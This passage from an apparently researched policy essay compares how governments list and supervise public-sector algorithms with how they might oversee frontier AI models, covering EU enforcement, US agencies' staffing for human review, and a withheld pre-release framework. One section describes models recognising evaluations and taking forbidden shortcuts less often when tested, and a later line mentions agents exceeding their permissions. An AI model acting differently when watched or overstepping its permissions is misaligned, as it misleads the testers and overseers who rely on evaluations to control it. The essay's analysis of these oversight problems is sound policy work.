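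Frontier disclosures are longer and more technical than a bias audit, so this is a discouraging precedent. The small number of companies to supervise is more encouraging. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. That would be about five people for each of the roughly 30 developers, whereas New York City's planned algorithm office would have one person for every 14 tools. It will be harder for the AI Office to recruit people who can evaluate a frontier model, since Christoph notes that there are few qualified evaluators even outside government.

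The EU's national authorities are further behind. Only eight member states had named a single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The delay matters more for overseeing the towns and agencies that use frontier models than for overseeing the models themselves, which the Commission supervises directly.

Agencies also lack people to supervise AI in daily use. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an October speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department. Rojas said of human review, "we just don't have the resources anymore", and wanted AI tools to do the work and report back. Rojas added that an agent should have minimal privileges, and should run without a person only if the agency has a good system for managing risk, has analysed its networks, and keeps a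 buffer zone between its internal systems and the internet.

Rojas correctly calculates that if an agent handles 1,000 security alerts a day and a person can properly check 50, full review takes 20 people. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, gives an example from the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Its fraud unit has about 500 staff and 250 AI models to help review four to five million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per employee, so staff can examine only a small selection.

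But restricting what an agent can do protects a network better than it protects a claimant, because an agent allowed only to recommend stopping a benefit can still recommend it for the wrong person. Rojas was speaking as a security official, and US rules still require suitable human oversight of high-impact AI. Another official at the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep people involved. Rojas's candid remarks are one official's view of one department, but they suggest that some agencies will report human oversight in their inventories without having enough people to provide it.

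Skills and shared knowledge are scarce too. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including Defense and Veterans Affairs, and found that none of the four systematically collected the lessons from them. In some cases, suppliers had introduced AI that the agency had not asked for. Agency leaders also told GAO about one recent use that was missing from the public inventory. In a separate review of privacy, GAO found that OMB's guidance gave direction on only two of ten challenges that experts had identified. One of the two was the need for better workforce skills.

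### Compulsion, a central team and outside audit

The EU comes closest to the combination that worked in Britain, because its rules are binding and a central office enforces them. The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice", but it can now also demand documents, test models and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

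The European Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act to more than 30 developers. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the recipients included some that had stayed away from the voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. In New South Wales, a letter from the ombudsman that had no legal force raised the number of reported systems by 46%, so letters backed by fines should do at least as well, but the results are not yet public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November.

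The Commission had asked those two companies for more because it judged that their voluntary disclosures didn't provide what it needed. This is a small piece of evidence for the fifth prediction.

The US federal scheme is voluntary, and its rules are not public. The executive order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created the basic structure of a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Others think developers have less choice than the text implies, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders cannot settle this by reading the framework, because the White House has kept it secret.

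The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law in August and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group acted because the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got early access, without oversight from Congress or the public, and the group did not trust this administration to choose fairly. In mid-September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

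The refusal itself contains some information. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and the government withheld every page:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, covering legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
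| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, trade secrets |

Some of this could reasonably stay secret, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers or what legal authority it rests on. Constantin reported in August that the framework was not classified, yet in October the government withheld it under an exemption for classified material. Officials may have classified it in between, or may be protecting only parts of it. British departments handle the same problem by publishing a record with the sensitive details removed.

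Laws in New York and California may fill part of the gap, but outside audit is their weakest element too. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require it to hire any. The state laws also may not last. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. A Senate bill from September would instead create a permanent AI Safety Board with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

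### Proposals for a model registry

The idea of a government list of frontier models is older than any of these rules. In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers would have to register their models and give the government basic information about them, much of it in confidence. Hadfield and three other researchers developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024), drawing on registers in other industries.

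Such a registry would avoid the worst problems of a use inventory. It would have few entries, each with an obvious owner, and officials could hardly dispute that a frontier model counts as AI. The EU already requires providers to notify the Commission of the riskiest models, which amounts to a confidential registry.

Governments would still need inventories of use alongside a model registry, and each would make the other more useful. Suppose testers discover that version 3 of a model often misreads dates of birth. The registry would identify the developer, who could fix the fault. To find the people whose benefits had already stopped because of it, officials would need to know which offices were using version 3, and for what. Officials could get this from a use inventory only if its entries named the model and version and kept the same identifiers from year to year. More than 700 entries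 in the US inventory for 2025 lack a public identifier.

### Why frontier models may be easier to oversee

Most of the failures in the government record happened while officials were finding and classifying systems. Officials did not know what their own offices ran, disagreed about what counted, and judged for themselves what was risky. Hardly any of this applies to frontier models, because a handful of firms make and announce them, and nobody seriously doubts that the most capable ones deserve attention. If listing and classification miss no risky systems, only assessment and repair can still fail. In the opening example, which uses invented rates, two thirds of the risky systems that reached assessment got a full one, and half of those were changed as a result. At those rates, one in three risky systems would be repaired instead of three in twenty.

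Outsiders can also test a model directly, which is the larger advantage. The judges in the SyRI case had to rely on the Dutch state's claim that its model was a simple decision tree. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can find out whether a model can break into a computer network by giving it that task and watching, without needing the developer's description. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. One good test is useful to every customer of the model, unlike an audit of one town's fraud score, which is little help in judging another town's.

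This is a strong argument that a government's failure to list its own chatbots doesn't by itself mean it can't oversee frontier AI. But the argument depends on testers having access to the models. The UK and US testers work largely by agreement with the companies, so a developer under commercial pressure could offer them less time or an earlier version. Conner also lists as uncertain whether the secret US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to American models, which it can hardly do without.

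### Why they may be harder

A company can use its best model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model has no launch, customers or press coverage, so outsiders face the same problem as people searching for an unlisted government algorithm. SB 53 addresses this better than most rules by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But the developers write these summaries themselves, so the office would need its own evidence to notice an omission.

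Once a model is on sale, there can be many more systems to oversee. Imagine that 40 agencies build 300 agents on one model. Some answer questions about opening hours, while others can close a case or stop a payment. A test of the model cannot cover every agent's combination of instructions, data and permissions. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, all 300 agents may behave differently at once, although no agency has changed anything or has any reason to update its entry. Some agencies protect themselves by approving only particular models. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration told the conference where Rojas spoke that his agency does this so that it can trust the models' output.

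Yearly reports suit software that changes slowly. New York City's children's services model has been in use since 2018, and a description of it from last March is probably still accurate. But if the compute used to train AI models doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold between annual reports. Although compute is only a rough guide to ability, a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's, and an annual report would record the change late.

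Direct testing has its own problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tested are now well behind the most capable ones.

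A model's ability to recognise tests makes the results misleading only if it also behaves differently in them. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real tasks but only 0.5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will see shortcuts in 1.4% of them (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%) and underestimate the real rate by more than a factor of three. A fraud score is the same whether an auditor or the benefits office runs the system, so the Dutch audits were trustworthy, though slow.

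Having few models and direct access to them is still an advantage, because these difficulties apply to different stages. Publicly available models are easier to find than government algorithms were. Finding internal models and knowing what a test result means for 300 agents in use are likely to be harder.

### Counting tools or measuring results

Ramos argues that governments have been measuring the wrong thing, because the number of tools an agency lists matters less than whether people get faster, fairer and more reliable access to services. Eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard, yet governments use much of their AI to look for fraud and errors. A system that wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed, even if it catches more fraud.

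Ramos's preferred example is Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need to work. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 35% more licences than in any previous two-year period, which brought workers an estimated $54 million in extra wages. These are better measures than a count of tools, but they do not show how much of the improvement was due to AI, since a department trying to clear a backlog may also change its forms, rules or staffing.

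Measuring results also requires a list of systems. To learn whether a fraud score wrongly stops benefits, somebody has to know that the score exists, which claimants it flagged and how their appeals ended. Robodebt's results were terrible for years, and the department had the figures. Inventories could usefully add one or two outcome fields, such as the share of a tool's recommendations that officials or appeals bodies later reversed. California's register entry for its fraud software gives no error rate and would be a good place to start.

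The equivalent for frontier models would be published incident figures, such as how often agents exceed their permissions and how quickly developers notice. These would help with faults that are common enough to count, but much less with rare catastrophes, because the count would stay at zero until the first one happened. For those risks, regulators will still have to judge developers by their tests and safeguards.
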